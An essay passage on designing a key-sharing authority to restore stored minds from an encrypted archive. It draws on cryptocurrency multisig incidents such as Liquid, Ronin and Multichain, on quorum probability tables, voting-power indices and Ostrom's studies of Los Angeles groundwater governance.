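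Replacing a holder's key can cause losses if it also changes the public address. The Liquid Network, a system for moving bitcoin, keeps users' deposits in a jointly controlled wallet, and its federation replaced one of its 15 keys in January 2023. Liquid Network (2023) warned members that deposit addresses created before the change would expire two weeks later, and that anything sent to them after that would be lost. Similarly, an archive depositor's software could go on encrypting her backups with a key that nobody holds any more. Proactive sharing avoids this because the secret and the matching public key stay the same, but someone who has already learned the whole secret still knows it after every reissue.

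Even when enough people hold shares to form a quorum, some of those shares may no longer work. ICANN's officers use their cards every few months, so they soon discover a faulty one, but by 2021 nobody had tested the recovery shareholders' cards for 11 years. Davies wanted to bring the shareholders together every five to ten years to test their cards and issue new ones, since smartcards eventually fail. IANA's policy requires each shareholder to prove possession once a year, which is stronger evidence than a written assurance.

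Rehearsals can reveal other gaps. At the same workshop, Stefan Ubbink of SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, said his colleagues had asked what they would do if they lost all their keys. They discovered that nobody was backing up all the keys that their system generated automatically. They now generate a year's worth at a time, so one backup covers them all. An archive's key holders could rehearse by restoring a dummy file every year, which would test the shares, the software and the disks together without waking a stored mind.

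### Liquid's emergency keys

The first four remedies work only if either the missing shares or a quorum survives. If five of the nine shares are permanently lost, only a weaker rule, agreed in advance, can open the archive. Liquid has had such a rule in place for years.

Fifteen companies each hold one key to Liquid's wallet, and any 11 can spend from it. Losing five keys would otherwise lock everyone's deposits forever, so any two of three emergency keys can also spend the money after a period of inactivity. Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid, holds all three. The 2-of-3 rule therefore protects depositors if a thief steals one emergency key, but offers little protection against Blockstream.

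Liquid measures inactivity in blocks, the batches of transactions that Bitcoin adds to its ledger about every ten minutes. According to Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?*, each new deposit gets a timer of 4,032 blocks, or 28 days. When the federation pays somebody, the change returns to the wallet with a new timer of 2,016 blocks, or 14 days. If a deposit hasn't moved for a week, the software sends it back to the same wallet, which restarts the timer. If the whole network stopped, the emergency keys would start to work on some deposits after seven days and on all of them after 28.

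In June 2020, one timer ran out although the network was working, and holders of the emergency keys could have spent 870 bitcoin, then worth about $8 million. James Prestwich, the developer who publicised the lapse, told CoinDesk that it lasted about an hour. Blockstream's own account, *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (Back, 2020), puts it at 40 minutes. Nobody used the emergency keys, and the federation's software then moved the money in the normal way. Prestwich complained that Blockstream's "administrator backdoor" had opened and that depositors had to trust one company during the lapse.

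The holders' servers and their key-storage devices had different timer settings, so the software sometimes restarted a timer shortly after it expired instead of before. Blockstream had known about the fault but put off the repair when the network held little money. Deposits then grew from 100 bitcoin in December 2019 to over 2,000, and by that time the pandemic was keeping engineers away from the devices, which they could update only by hand. The temporary fix restarted the timers a week earlier, but it also meant that after a real stoppage the emergency keys would begin to work in seven days instead of the intended 14.

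Such a timer could run out while all 15 holders were alive and cooperating, because it measures only whether somebody has restarted it. In a later breakdown, in October 2021, an upgrade stopped Liquid's own ledger for 22 hours, but the timers didn't expire because separate software kept moving the deposits, as Blockstream's *Response to AJ Towns' Blog Post about Liquid Consensus Changes* explains. A restoration authority could likewise separate its proof that the holders are alive from its everyday work, so that a failed computer or a postponed meeting doesn't count as a catastrophe.

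The evidence suggests that Liquid's waiting period has not changed since then and is still 4,032 blocks (28 days), but accounts differ, and some give 8,064 blocks (56 days). The October 2021 upgrade let the federation lengthen the timers, but Blockstream's *How does Liquid Bitcoin (LBTC) work?* gives 4,032 blocks as the current value. Sawinyh (2026), in *Liquid Network*, still gave 28 days when describing the software bug behind that September's loss of about 4,000 bitcoin, though he may have relied on the same help pages. Liquid Network's *Liquid Technical Overview* mentions only "an extended period of time". An archive should publish its waiting period and every change to it, because holders who don't know how long they have can't be sure of stopping a false alarm.

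Andrew Poelstra, who worked on an early version of Liquid, has proposed a safer design in which the emergency keys can only move money to a holding area, and the original keys can take it back for a set time. He described it in a message that another developer posted in *CTV+CSFS*, a discussion on a Bitcoin forum. The early version of Liquid had something similar, but the developers found it too difficult to keep synchronized with the rest of the system. An archive could copy only part of this design, because the other key holders can't undo the decryption of a mind by an emergency quorum. They could require a month's public notice before the mind runs on approved hardware, which would give a surviving quorum time to object.

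### Dropping from five holders to three

Suppose opening the archive normally takes five of the nine holders, but three are enough after a long silence. Computers across the Bitcoin network enforce Liquid's waiting period by rejecting withdrawals that come too early. A key share has no timer, so if the founders also split the key under a 3-of-9 rule and handed out those shares, any three holders could open the archive on the first day.

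Somebody else would therefore have to enforce the delay. The dealer could calculate two extra points on the key's curve and give one to each of two outside bodies. The first would publish its point after a year of silence, and the second after two years. One published point would reduce the number of holders needed from five to four, and two would reduce it to three. But three holders who corrupted both bodies would not have to wait at all, and the fallback would lose one of these reductions for each body that disappeared.

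Publishing a point by mistake is hard to reverse. If five holders turn up, they can reissue their shares so that the published points don't work with the new ones, but anyone who kept an old share could still combine it with the published points.

Requiring fewer holders for a quorum greatly improves the chance of reaching one when disasters are severe. In the earlier binomial table, lowering the requirement from five holders to three raises that chance from 50% to 91% if each holder has an even chance of surviving. If each has a 90% chance, the change adds almost nothing.

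The fallback also gives a faction a reason to kill or isolate holders. Under a fixed 5-of-9 rule, a faction that controls three institutions gains nothing by destroying the others, because it would still be two short and might lock itself out permanently. With the fallback, it can keep its own three silent and cut off two of the other six. The remaining four can't form a quorum, so the faction only has to wait for the fallback to take effect. Silencing an institution is usually much easier than corrupting it, since an arrest, a bomb or a cut cable may be enough.

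This risk depends heavily on how many holders it takes to restart the waiting period. The faction has to silence only two of the other six holders if restarting takes a full quorum of five, but four if any three can restart it by signing a message. The table gives the chance that a faction can open the archive under each rule. It assumes that the faction has a 10% chance of controlling each holder, that all its own holders survive because it planned the attack, and that the outside bodies are honest.

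| Chance that each other holder can respond | No fallback | Fallback, five holders needed to restart the wait | Fallback, three holders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.09% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 0.09% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

In ordinary times, a fallback that takes five holders to stop probably does more harm than good. It raises the chance of capture by about 0.8 percentage points and removes a 0.09% chance of deadlock, so it is justified only if deadlock is at least about nine times as bad as capture. If three holders can stop it, the fallback adds almost no risk of capture. In a catastrophe that silences half the holders, the three-holder version adds 1.9 points to the chance of capture and 41 points to the chance of a surviving quorum, so rejecting it would make sense only if capture were more than 21 times as bad as losing everyone.

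The three-holder version also has a drawback: three stubborn survivors can keep restarting the wait and recreate the deadlock. This matters only when fewer than five other holders are left, since five can open the archive without them. Restarting the wait also lets holders who have considered a restoration and refused it show that they are still there. Otherwise, three supporters could treat the refusal as silence and go ahead with the restoration once the wait ended.

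Lowering the quorum only to four holders is a better trade-off. If half the holders are likely to die, this first step raises the chance of a quorum from 50.0% to 74.6%. It raises the chance of capture only from 0.09% to 0.8%, even under the rule that five holders are needed to restart the wait. The second step adds another 16 points to the chance of a quorum but 4 points to the chance of capture, which is a reason to make the wait before it longer, provided the disks will last.

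A fallback to three also removes the guarantee that any two quorums share a member. Suppose a war splits the nine institutions into three groups of three that can't reach each other. Each group hears nothing for two years, concludes that the other six are dead, and restores the same families. Under the fixed rule, none of the groups could have acted. The fallback to four has a milder version of this problem, because two groups of four could each go ahead.

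The founders could prevent duplicates by naming one institution for each household and requiring it to be among the three. If each institution had a 50% chance of surviving, however, only about 48% of households on average would have a usable quorum. Without the requirement, there would be a 91% chance of being able to restore everyone. That seems a large sacrifice to prevent duplicates, which would cause painful disputes, when the requirement would leave many households with nobody awake. Where groups might be competing for the same machines, an emergency quorum could restore people only on hardware in its own territory.

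How long to wait depends on whether the founders are more afraid of acting on a false alarm or of acting too late. Liquid's customers want their money back within weeks, so it accepts a short wait and the false alarms that come with it. The search for Kaminsky's share took months even though his family, the bank and the courts were all working normally, so an archive that treated a month's silence as death would often be wrong. Stored minds don't experience the delay, so a first wait of a year or more is reasonable while someone is maintaining the disks. But a two-year timer is useless if the maintenance staff are dead and the disks may fail within six months. The founders should therefore let the investigators shorten the wait if they find the archive is decaying, but only after a public warning that gives any three surviving holders time to answer.

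## Preventing one faction from controlling the quorum

The capture figures so far assume that a faction has a 10% chance of controlling each holder and must win them over one at a time. A real faction may gain several at once, and may also get what it wants from holders it doesn't control.

A faction can gain control of the quorum most directly by appointing its members. A government that chooses the directors of five of the nine institutions controls a 5-of-9 quorum without bribing or threatening anyone. Gaining control by filling vacancies usually takes longer, because members leave one by one, but a catastrophe can empty many seats at once. Suppose four holders die, three of the five survivors belong to one faction, and the rules let a majority of survivors fill the vacancies. Those three can pick all four new members, giving the faction seven of the nine seats. It is safer to let each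 institution that still exists replace its own representative.

A host state can coerce an honest holder. It can order a library on its territory to hand over a key share, arrest the librarian who refuses, and forbid the staff to warn the other eight institutions. If all the holders use the same supplier, its equipment could leak every share, which would be harder to notice. Delegation can also give one holder another's vote. A holder that is short of staff may let another sign on its behalf, and that permission may remain in force after the shortage ends.

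A faction that controls the holders' information can steer their vote without controlling any of them. The holders rely on reports about which minds were destroyed, whether the danger is over, and what a backup contains. Whoever writes those reports can mislead honest holders into approving a wrongful restoration, even unanimously.

### Three failures of shared control

The clearest cases of one faction controlling a quorum come from businesses that hold cryptocurrency for their customers under shared keys. Attacks on an archive may be rarer, because a thief can spend stolen money at once but would need computers and a use for the minds in a stolen archive. Shared control of an archive would still have much the same weaknesses.

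Ronin is a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. In early 2022, its bridge, which held customers' deposits while they used the network, released money whenever five of nine validators approved. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. A fifth validator belonged to a separate organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign for it during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, an intruder in Sky Mavis's systems was therefore able to produce five approvals and take cryptocurrency worth about $600 million. The company noticed the theft six days later, after a customer couldn't make a withdrawal.

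With nine independent validators and a 10% chance of controlling each, an intruder would have had a 0.09% chance of reaching a quorum. But the validators were not independent, and the risk depended on the chance of getting into one company. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold from five to eight, so that four validators and a borrowed vote would no longer be enough. However, if each validator has a 90% chance of being available, an 8-of-9 rule fails 22.5% of the time. Customers of a bridge can wait for a missing validator to come back, whereas an archive might never reopen. An archive's founders would do better to make every delegation expire after a few days and to forbid any institution to cast more than one vote besides its own. A stricter authority could ban delegation altogether, but absences would then leave more votes uncast.

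Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between networks, told customers that it divided its keys among many separate computers. In May 2023, Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. In July, the rest of the team announced that all those computers ran under his personal cloud account, which nobody else could access. By then someone had moved more than $100 million out without the team's authorisation, and the service closed.

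Splitting the key had not kept the shares apart. The team was locked out, as in a deadlock, while somebody else could still move the money, as in a capture. Customers could not detect the problem, because a signature made with a shared key looks the same wherever the shares are. To guard against this, an archive's founders could send auditors to all nine sites and require each institution's own staff to use its share, on its own premises, in the yearly rehearsal.

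Liquid's signers, by contrast, held separate keys. On 6 September 2026, Liquid paid out about 4,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $320 million, that it should have kept. No one had stolen a key, according to Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026). The cryptocurrency news site Protos found in *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* that the payment carried exactly the 11 valid signatures required.

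Liquid's users deposit bitcoin and receive tokens, which they can exchange back for bitcoin. A software fault let the attackers create about 4,000 tokens with no deposit behind them and then redeem them. Each signer's software checked that the user had given up enough tokens and that the payment was going to an approved address (Narula, 2026). The attackers' requests passed both checks. Narula, who researches digital currencies, thinks even 10,000 or 100,000 signers would not have made Liquid meaningfully safer.

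She adds that this is a little imprecise, because some computers on the network did reject the block containing the withdrawal. One belonged to mempool.space, a Liquid member that publishes its own audit of the reserves, while Blockstream's accepted the block. Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network* reports that the computers that rejected it were running official versions of the software without the fault. They therefore had a different version of the same program rather than an independently written one, and the rejection was partly luck. The computers that handled the payment had the faulty version.

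Accounts of the fault's history differ. Gizmodo, citing a pseudonymous developer, says a recent update meant to fix an older fault introduced this one. An early report by CVJ.CH (2026) says a Blockstream developer had written a fix on 3 August that was missing from the version in use. On either account, the signers depended on whoever wrote and distributed their software. Gizmodo quotes the Bitcoin developer Michael Folkson as saying that "whoever writes and pushes the 'if valid…' code can move the funds."

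The attackers called themselves white hats, researchers who look for faults to get them fixed. They returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day and kept about 600. Crypto Valley Journal (2026) reports that they also demanded a 10% reward, which Blockstream refused to pay, calling their conduct "a crime, not responsible disclosure". Blockstream eventually covered the shortfall with its own bitcoin. According to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026), the last deposits arrived on 2 November, and Liquid announced the next day that its reserves matched its tokens again. Some direct withdrawals had resumed, but Liquid did not say in the announcement whether all restrictions were over. It also promised to change its governance and to give details later.

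An archive could fail in the same way if all nine holders used the same program to confirm that a backup was genuine. If a forged backup passed the program's check, all nine would vote for it in good faith, and no company could make up the loss from its own reserves.

### When nine holders amount to three

Suppose the nine holders form three blocs of three, each answering to one government, and every bloc votes as one. If a faction has a 10% chance of controlling each bloc, it needs two of them for a 5-of-9 quorum. The chance that it gets at least two is

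3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The chance of capture is then 2.8%, about 31 times the figure for nine independent holders. Raising the threshold to six doesn't change this, since two blocs together have six votes. A threshold of seven requires all three blocs and lowers the chance of capture to 0.1%, but losing any one bloc would then make the archive inaccessible. If each bloc independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one is 27%.

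The next table compares three ways of grouping nine holders. A faction has a 10% chance of controlling each group, and a disaster has a 10% chance of destroying each group. Under 5-of-9, the chances of capture and deadlock are equal, because capture requires controlling five holders and deadlock requires losing five.

| Grouping | Capture under 5-of-9 | Deadlock under 5-of-9 | Capture under 6-of-9 | Deadlock under 6-of-9 |
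|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate holders | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| Four pairs and one separate holder | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Three blocs of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Even one bloc raises the chance of capture considerably. If three holders vote together and the other six are independent, the chance is 1.1% under 5-of-9 and 0.16% under 6-of-9. The higher threshold helps here because the faction still has to find three more holders separately.

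Shared software can make all nine holders act as a single bloc. If they rely completely on the same program, and it has a 1% chance of accepting a particular forgery, the forgery has a 1% chance of success under any threshold from one to nine.

A bloc also has more influence than its number of seats suggests. The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures each voter's influence by counting the possible combinations of yes and no votes in which that voter could reverse the outcome by switching sides. Dividing that count by the sum of all voters' counts gives the voter's share of the power.

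The Council of the European Economic Community, where member governments voted on common laws, had 17 votes in 1958. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 to pass.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy | 4 each | 23.5% each | 23.8% each |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 11.8% each | 14.3% each |
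| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% |

Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other states cast exactly 11 votes in favour. This was impossible because each had two or four votes, so their total was always even. For some other decisions, the treaty also required at least four of the six states to agree. Luxembourg had some power there, because France, West Germany and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state.

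The same arithmetic applies to a divided archive. Under a 5-of-9 rule, nine independent holders have 11% of the power each. If four of them form a bloc and the other five stay independent, the bloc has 44% of the seats but 75% of the power, and each independent holder has 5%. Under 6-of-9, the bloc's share of the power falls to 57%. If a fifth holder joins the bloc under 5-of-9, the remaining four have no power, as Luxembourg did, even though they are still listed as holders and attend every meeting.

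The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it can't predict how a particular authority will vote. It also leaves out powers other than voting, such as deciding which proposals reach the holders. It is better suited to testing a draft constitution, because it shows how much voting power each holder would have if some of the others voted as a bloc.

### Restoring one's own supporters

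A restoration authority can change its own electorate, because the people it restores may then have a claim to help run it. One faction could gain control if its members are restored first, even if every restored mind is a distinct person with a good claim to live. This differs from the earlier problem of votes for copied minds, which concerned one person multiplied many times.

Suppose a faction holds four of the nine seats under a 5-of-9 rule. It needs one outside vote to restore a group of its supporters. If each of the other five holders has a 10% chance of agreeing, whether by mistake or in return for a favour, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. If one does, and the authority then creates two seats for the restored minds, who elect two of the faction's allies, the faction will have six of eleven seats. That is a majority, so it will no longer need outside votes.

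A higher threshold delays this but may not prevent it. Under 6-of-9, the faction has four seats and needs two outside votes for its first restoration. If it gains two seats as a result, it holds six of 11. The threshold must then rise to seven to keep the same protection against two dishonest holders, so the faction needs one outside vote. If it wins again and gains another two seats, it holds eight of 13, which meets the new threshold of eight.

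A recent case from decentralised finance, where people who own a project's tokens vote on how to run it, may have followed a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports a blockchain researcher's claim that an attacker won control of the project Hifi Finance in one last-minute vote. About $1 million in collateral then moved, and the attacker later created 25 million new voting tokens. This is one person's account, and creating tokens takes far less effort than restoring people, but it illustrates why the winner of one vote shouldn't decide who takes part in the next.

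One remedy is to fix the number of seats and the institutions that fill them until restoration is complete. Each institution can still replace a representative who dies. A faction that restores its allies then gains no votes from them, and still needs outside support for each further restoration.

The main objection is that restored minds would have no say in how they are governed. They would have homes and jobs, but nine institutions they had no part in choosing would decide what hardware was safe for them and when their relatives would wake. On the all-subjected principle, they have as strong a claim to take part as anyone. The freeze could also last as long as the century-long queue described earlier, and the holders could extend their rule by never finishing the restorations.

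Alternatively, the founders can allot seats to restored minds in advance. They might create nine seats for the institutions and two for restored minds, with guardians filling those two until there are restored minds to elect representatives. If the threshold is seven votes, a faction that holds four institutions and captures both reserved seats is one vote short. Further restorations can't add to its total, but capturing the reserved seats reduces the number of outside votes it needs from three to one.

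The founders could further limit a faction's influence by letting only minds restored by lottery vote for the reserved seats. If a faction's supporters make up a fifth of the households in the archive, they will make up about a fifth of those drawn, and the chance that they are a majority of the first hundred households is below one in a billion. A faction that persuaded the holders to restore chosen people out of turn would gain no voters, though those people could reasonably object to being excluded. A lottery also reproduces any bias in the archive, so if only the rich could afford backups, the rich would elect both seats.

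Advance allotment with a lottery electorate seems better than a complete freeze, mainly because a century is too long to govern people without their consent. As soon as the first restored minds wake, they could also join the panel that approves conditions and hardware. They know most about those conditions, and a faction that captured their seats couldn't use those seats to authorise another restoration.

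### What the defences cost

A cap on the number of holders in one jurisdiction makes state coercion harder. With at most two in each country, no two governments can reach a threshold of five. In the earlier table, replacing three blocs of three with four pairs and one separate holder lowers both capture and deadlock from 2.8% to 0.9% under 5-of-9. Under 6-of-9, capture falls further, to 0.4%, but deadlock rises to 5.2%, because losing two pairs leaves only five holders, whereas losing one bloc of three leaves the required six.

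A cap may also force the founders to pass over a reliable institution for a weaker one abroad. It doesn't protect against allied governments acting together, or against a single supplier that serves holders in nine countries. One man's account controlled all of Multichain's computers, and would have done so even if they had been spread across every continent.

Requiring separate majorities in several categories of holder protects against a faction that dominates one kind of institution. The authority might need two votes from three national archives, two from three universities, and two from three organisations that represent digital minds. A faction that controls every national archive would still need four votes from the other two categories. Like the compartmented key schemes discussed earlier, this arrangement also gives each category a veto. If each category has a 10% chance of refusing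 a good proposal, and they decide independently, the authority rejects 27% of good proposals. The categories must also depend on different people, since a government that owns the archives and funds the universities could control two categories.

Staggered terms slow down capture through appointments. If one seat on a 6-of-9 authority changes hands each year, somebody who gains control of every appointment needs six years to fill six seats. If all terms ended together, they could fill those seats in a day. Staggered terms also prevent an authority from quickly replacing members who turn out to be corrupt or incompetent. Members should stay until a successor arrives, because a catastrophe may kill the people who make the appointments, and if members had to leave when their terms ended, four missed appointments would leave the authority without a quorum.

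A departing member may have copied the institution's key share, so the holders need to reissue their shares at every handover. Otherwise, six former members could eventually open the archive together. Staggered terms also offer little protection against a government that expects to stay in power for decades.

Independently written checks are the most direct safeguard against a loss like Liquid's. Suppose three teams each write a program to test whether backups are genuine, and three of the nine holders use each program. A 6-of-9 quorum then requires at least two programs to accept a backup. If each program has a 1% chance of accepting a forgery and they fail independently, the chance that two or more accept it is 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single shared program.

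However, separate teams often make the same mistakes. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to one specification, and found that several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The true figure for three programs therefore lies between 0.03% and 1%. Separate checks also can't expose a false report that deceives the teams, such as one about whether an attacker has left the machines.

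Programs that produce different results can also block a legitimate restoration. Liquid's ledger halted in October 2021 after a software check shut down six of its 15 signers. The other nine reported errors but kept running because they had an earlier version of the software, according to Liquid Network's *Liquid Hard Fork Diagnostic Report*. This left Liquid two short of the 11 signers it needed for a quorum.

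People may also learn to ignore a monitor that raises false alarms. In January 2026, mempool.space's monitor showed only 3,463 bitcoin backing 4,199 Liquid tokens. Blockstream's chief executive, Adam Back, told Protos that mempool.space had not upgraded its software and was checking old addresses (*Adam Back says Liquid BTC is collateralized after dashboard problem*). Eight months later, the same organisation's computer correctly rejected the withdrawal, but anyone who had learned in January to ignore its warnings would have ignored that one too.

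The rule for handling a single rejection therefore matters. If approval from two of the three programs is enough to proceed, and each program wrongly rejects a genuine backup 5% of the time, the holders are stuck only 0.7% of the time. If any rejection stops the process, they are stuck 14% of the time. A reasonable compromise is for a rejection to start a short pause while people investigate. Under the thresholds proposed earlier, though, three holders can renew a pause, and three holders share each program, so one faulty program could keep a restoration on hold until somebody repaired it. The holders need a way to replace a program that independent reviewers have found to be wrong.

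A public waiting period gives people time to act on such objections. Liquid had none for ordinary withdrawals, and paid out just over twenty minutes after the request, according to CVJ.CH. The payment took about 95% of its reserves. Mempool.space's public audit recorded it as unauthorised, so even a day's delay might have given someone time to stop it. Narula recommends "speed bumps on withdrawals", and Gizmodo notes that some rival systems already have them. SideSwap, which passed the bitcoin on to the attackers, later admitted it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals.

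An archive could give a month's notice before restoring any group of minds, as proposed earlier for emergency restorations, and limit the first group to a hundred households. The notice should state how the holders chose the group and where the minds will run, but omit names to protect privacy. Outsiders could then see if the list was full of one party's members, or if the proposed data centre belonged to an ally of the holders who voted for it. A holder who calls a pause must be able to enforce it, for example through data centres that refuse to run any mind during a pause, because otherwise the public would know about the restoration in advance but be unable to prevent it.

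If the holders announce each group while the previous one is waking, the wait adds one month to the whole restoration instead of one month per group. The wait does more harm when the disks are failing or the surviving hardware may soon lose power. A faction can also exploit it by raising false objections near the end of every notice period. The holders might cut the notice to a week in an emergency, but the Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, so a short notice period also requires people whose job is to read every notice on the day it appears.

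## Dividing authority among several centres: lessons from Ostrom

The safeguards described so far assume a single body, with nobody else able to act if it fails. A polycentric arrangement would give a stored mind more than one chance of being restored, but the centres would have to share whatever machines survived.

In the mid-twentieth century, many American reformers saw the overlapping cities and districts in each metropolitan area as "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the reformers' ideal of a single dominant centre "Gargantua", and proposed thinking of metropolitan areas as polycentric instead. A decade later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom recalled that by "polycentric" they had meant having many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. Such centres work as a system only if they take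 account of one another, for example by competing, signing contracts or bringing disputes to a common forum. Whether they do has to be checked case by case.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and closest colleague, tested this idea on policing. In studies of several American cities in the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared large centralised departments with smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, and found no case in which the large department did better. Departments rarely duplicated each other's work, but areas with only a few providers of radio communication and crime laboratories were more efficient. An archive should be wary of copying that arrangement, because a single laboratory checking every centre's backups for forgeries could mislead them all at once, as Liquid's shared software did.

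### The pumping race under Los Angeles

Ostrom's best-known evidence on shared resources includes the basins of sand and gravel that hold water beneath the Los Angeles area. In 1985, pumping this water cost about $134 per acre-foot (enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot), while imported water cost $240. The basins are also valuable as storage. Replacing one of them, West Basin, with water towers would have cost about $3 billion.

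Rain refills a groundwater basin slowly, and its safe yield is the amount that people can pump each year without depleting it. If people pump more than that for long enough, the gravel can compact and hold less water, and near the coast seawater seeps in. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) explains why people overpumped for decades anyway. A neighbour could take any water that a pumper left in the ground, and under California law a company could strengthen its claim by pumping continuously. Nobody knew how much the others were taking. Lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend the pumping later.

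Raymond Basin, which lies inland, was the first of three basins to stop the race. Pasadena pumped about as much as the other 30 producers together. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut in the 1930s, failed, and sued the others in 1937. A state agency investigated at the court's request and reported in 1943 that producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely supply 21,900.

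The lawsuit meant that if talks failed, a judge would decide who bore the cut, and the producers could not return to the pumping race. The law was too confused for anyone to predict the judge's decision. Within six months, the producers had drafted an agreement to cut everyone's pumping by the same proportion. All but one of the 32 parties eventually signed, and the judge adopted the terms in December 1944.

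West Basin was harder because it had about 500 producers, none of them dominant, and seawater was already reaching wells near the shore while producers inland felt safe. An investigator recommended a limit of 30,000 acre-feet a year, but by 1952 producers were pumping 90,000. A committee of the producers' own lawyers and engineers settled on about 64,000. Since nobody wanted to be the only one to cut back, the committee wrote a contract that bound no one until producers with 80% of the rights had signed and the court had approved it. By November 1954, the signatories held 82.5% of the rights. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign and saved at least $100,000 by pumping more than its allotment. It appealed against the final judgment of 1961, lost, and then complied.

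Neighbouring Central Basin learned from West Basin's experience. Its producers agreed on most of their terms before going to court in 1962, then finished in four years for about $450,000. West Basin had needed 16 years to get a judgment, and the whole case cost about $3 million.

In each basin, a court-appointed monitor called a watermaster checks the meters and publishes what every party pumped that year. The watermaster tries to stay neutral and leaves the parties to take offenders to court. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its allotment for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the violation, and the company soon complied. The holders of water rights pay two-thirds of the watermaster's costs and can ask the court to appoint a different one. Ostrom found that violations had been insignificant over a combined 107 years of operation.

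The pumping limits in West and Central Basins were still above the safe yield, so in 1959 voters created a district that taxes pumping in both basins and spends the money on refilling them. The district bought water from one agency and had another put it into the ground, including through wells along the coast that hold back seawater. In 1966 its supplier announced a price change that would make the water much more expensive, so the district found another source. By 1987 it was paying $8 per acre-foot for reclaimed water and $153 for the original supplier's. The lower basins also had to deal with their upstream neighbours. Porse describes their 1965 agreement over the water flowing between them, known as the Long Beach Judgment.

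No single agency owns or runs these basins. Ostrom reports an estimate that water cost users $185 to $236 per acre-foot under this system, and would have cost about $740 if they had needed to replace all their groundwater with imports. But the approach did not work everywhere. Producers in San Bernardino County also went to court and created a special district, though for a whole region instead of one basin, and they were still overpumping when she wrote. Success has also made the rules rigid. According to UCLA, pumping and storage rights have stayed fixed for decades and now limit how much water the parties can store for droughts.

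### Eight principles and 77 cases

Ostrom compared irrigation systems, mountain pastures and forests that communities had managed for generations, and identified eight principles their arrangements shared. She found all eight in the Los Angeles basins too. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás collected 91 studies that bore on the principles and coded 77 cases described in them.

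In the table, a case supports a principle if the principle was present and the community managed its resource successfully, or if the principle was absent and the community failed. The other combinations count against it. Cox and colleagues split three of the principles into two parts, so each of those rows has two results.

| Principle | In the Los Angeles basins | Cases for and against |
|---|---|---|
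| Clear boundaries | Judgments listed who could pump, and surveys mapped the basins | Users: 53 to 10. Resource: 29 to 13 |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs | Each basin negotiated its own limit, and producers shared the cuts proportionally | Fit: 25 to 5. Proportion: 20 to 2 |
| Most of those affected can help to change the rules | Producers worked through associations and the new district | 36 to 13 |
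| Monitors who answer to the users | The watermaster reported on everyone, and producers could seek a replacement | Monitors exist: 50 to 13. They answer to users: 35 to 3 |
| Penalties that start small | Publicity came first and court action later | 25 to 11 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Associations met regularly, with the court in reserve | 32 to 10 |
| Governments let users organise | California allowed them to create districts | 35 to 16 |
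| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | Local associations worked with district, county and state agencies | 34 to 17 |

Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Accountable monitors had the strongest support. Communities succeeded in 27 of the 28 cases with them, but in only two of the ten without them. Nested bodies, the principle closest to polycentric governance, had the weakest support. They were present in 27 successes and 13 failures, a link weak enough that it could plausibly be due to chance.

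The counts probably overstate the support for the principles somewhat. The researchers drew partly on a special collection at Ostrom's own university, and they relied on each author's judgment of whether a community had succeeded. Some rows rest on only 22 or 30 cases because many cases lacked information. Cause and effect can also be reversed. One Indian study in the review found that villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because people hired guards once their forests were in trouble.

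Cox and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports the principles as tendencies rather than guarantees, and were unsure whether they hold for anything much larger than a community. They proposed keeping the first two principles split and dividing monitoring differently, with one part covering the users' behaviour and the other the state of the resource. Ostrom adopted these changes. An archive needs both kinds of monitoring, because inspectors could count every restoration correctly and still miss failing disks.

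### Whether an archive is a commons

The Ostroms sorted goods by asking whether one person's use leaves less for others, and how hard it is to keep people out. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, scores high on both. An encrypted archive scores low on both, because one centre can copy a backup without taking anything from another, and nobody without the key can use it. The archive is therefore like a theatre, which can admit more people with little effect on the rest of the audience but can also lock its doors. If the key leaks, keeping people out becomes almost impossible, though there is still no shortage of copies.

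Restored minds need computers, electricity and land, each of which can support only so many people. But scarcity alone does not make a resource a commons. A fenced data centre with one owner is private property, however badly others need it. The closest match to a Los Angeles groundwater basin would be a surviving power grid that several centres use and none can easily be excluded from, or a pool of machines that the centres have agreed to share.

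The safe yield of a shared power grid is the number of minds it can run indefinitely. Suppose it can run 30,000 and the centres wake 40,000. Pumpers who overuse a basin can take less water, but people already running can't give up their places without going into storage or dying. Slowing every mind down by a quarter would be fairer, and would closely resemble the proportional cuts in Raymond Basin. But the rest of the world would not slow down with them, so it is better to agree on a limit in advance.

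Maintaining the archive presents the opposite problem. If three centres hold identical copies, each can save money by neglecting its own and relying on the other two. All three copies may then decay even though no one decided to abandon them. Every centre therefore needs inspections and a fixed maintenance budget, because limiting use would not keep the disks working.

### Which principles carry over

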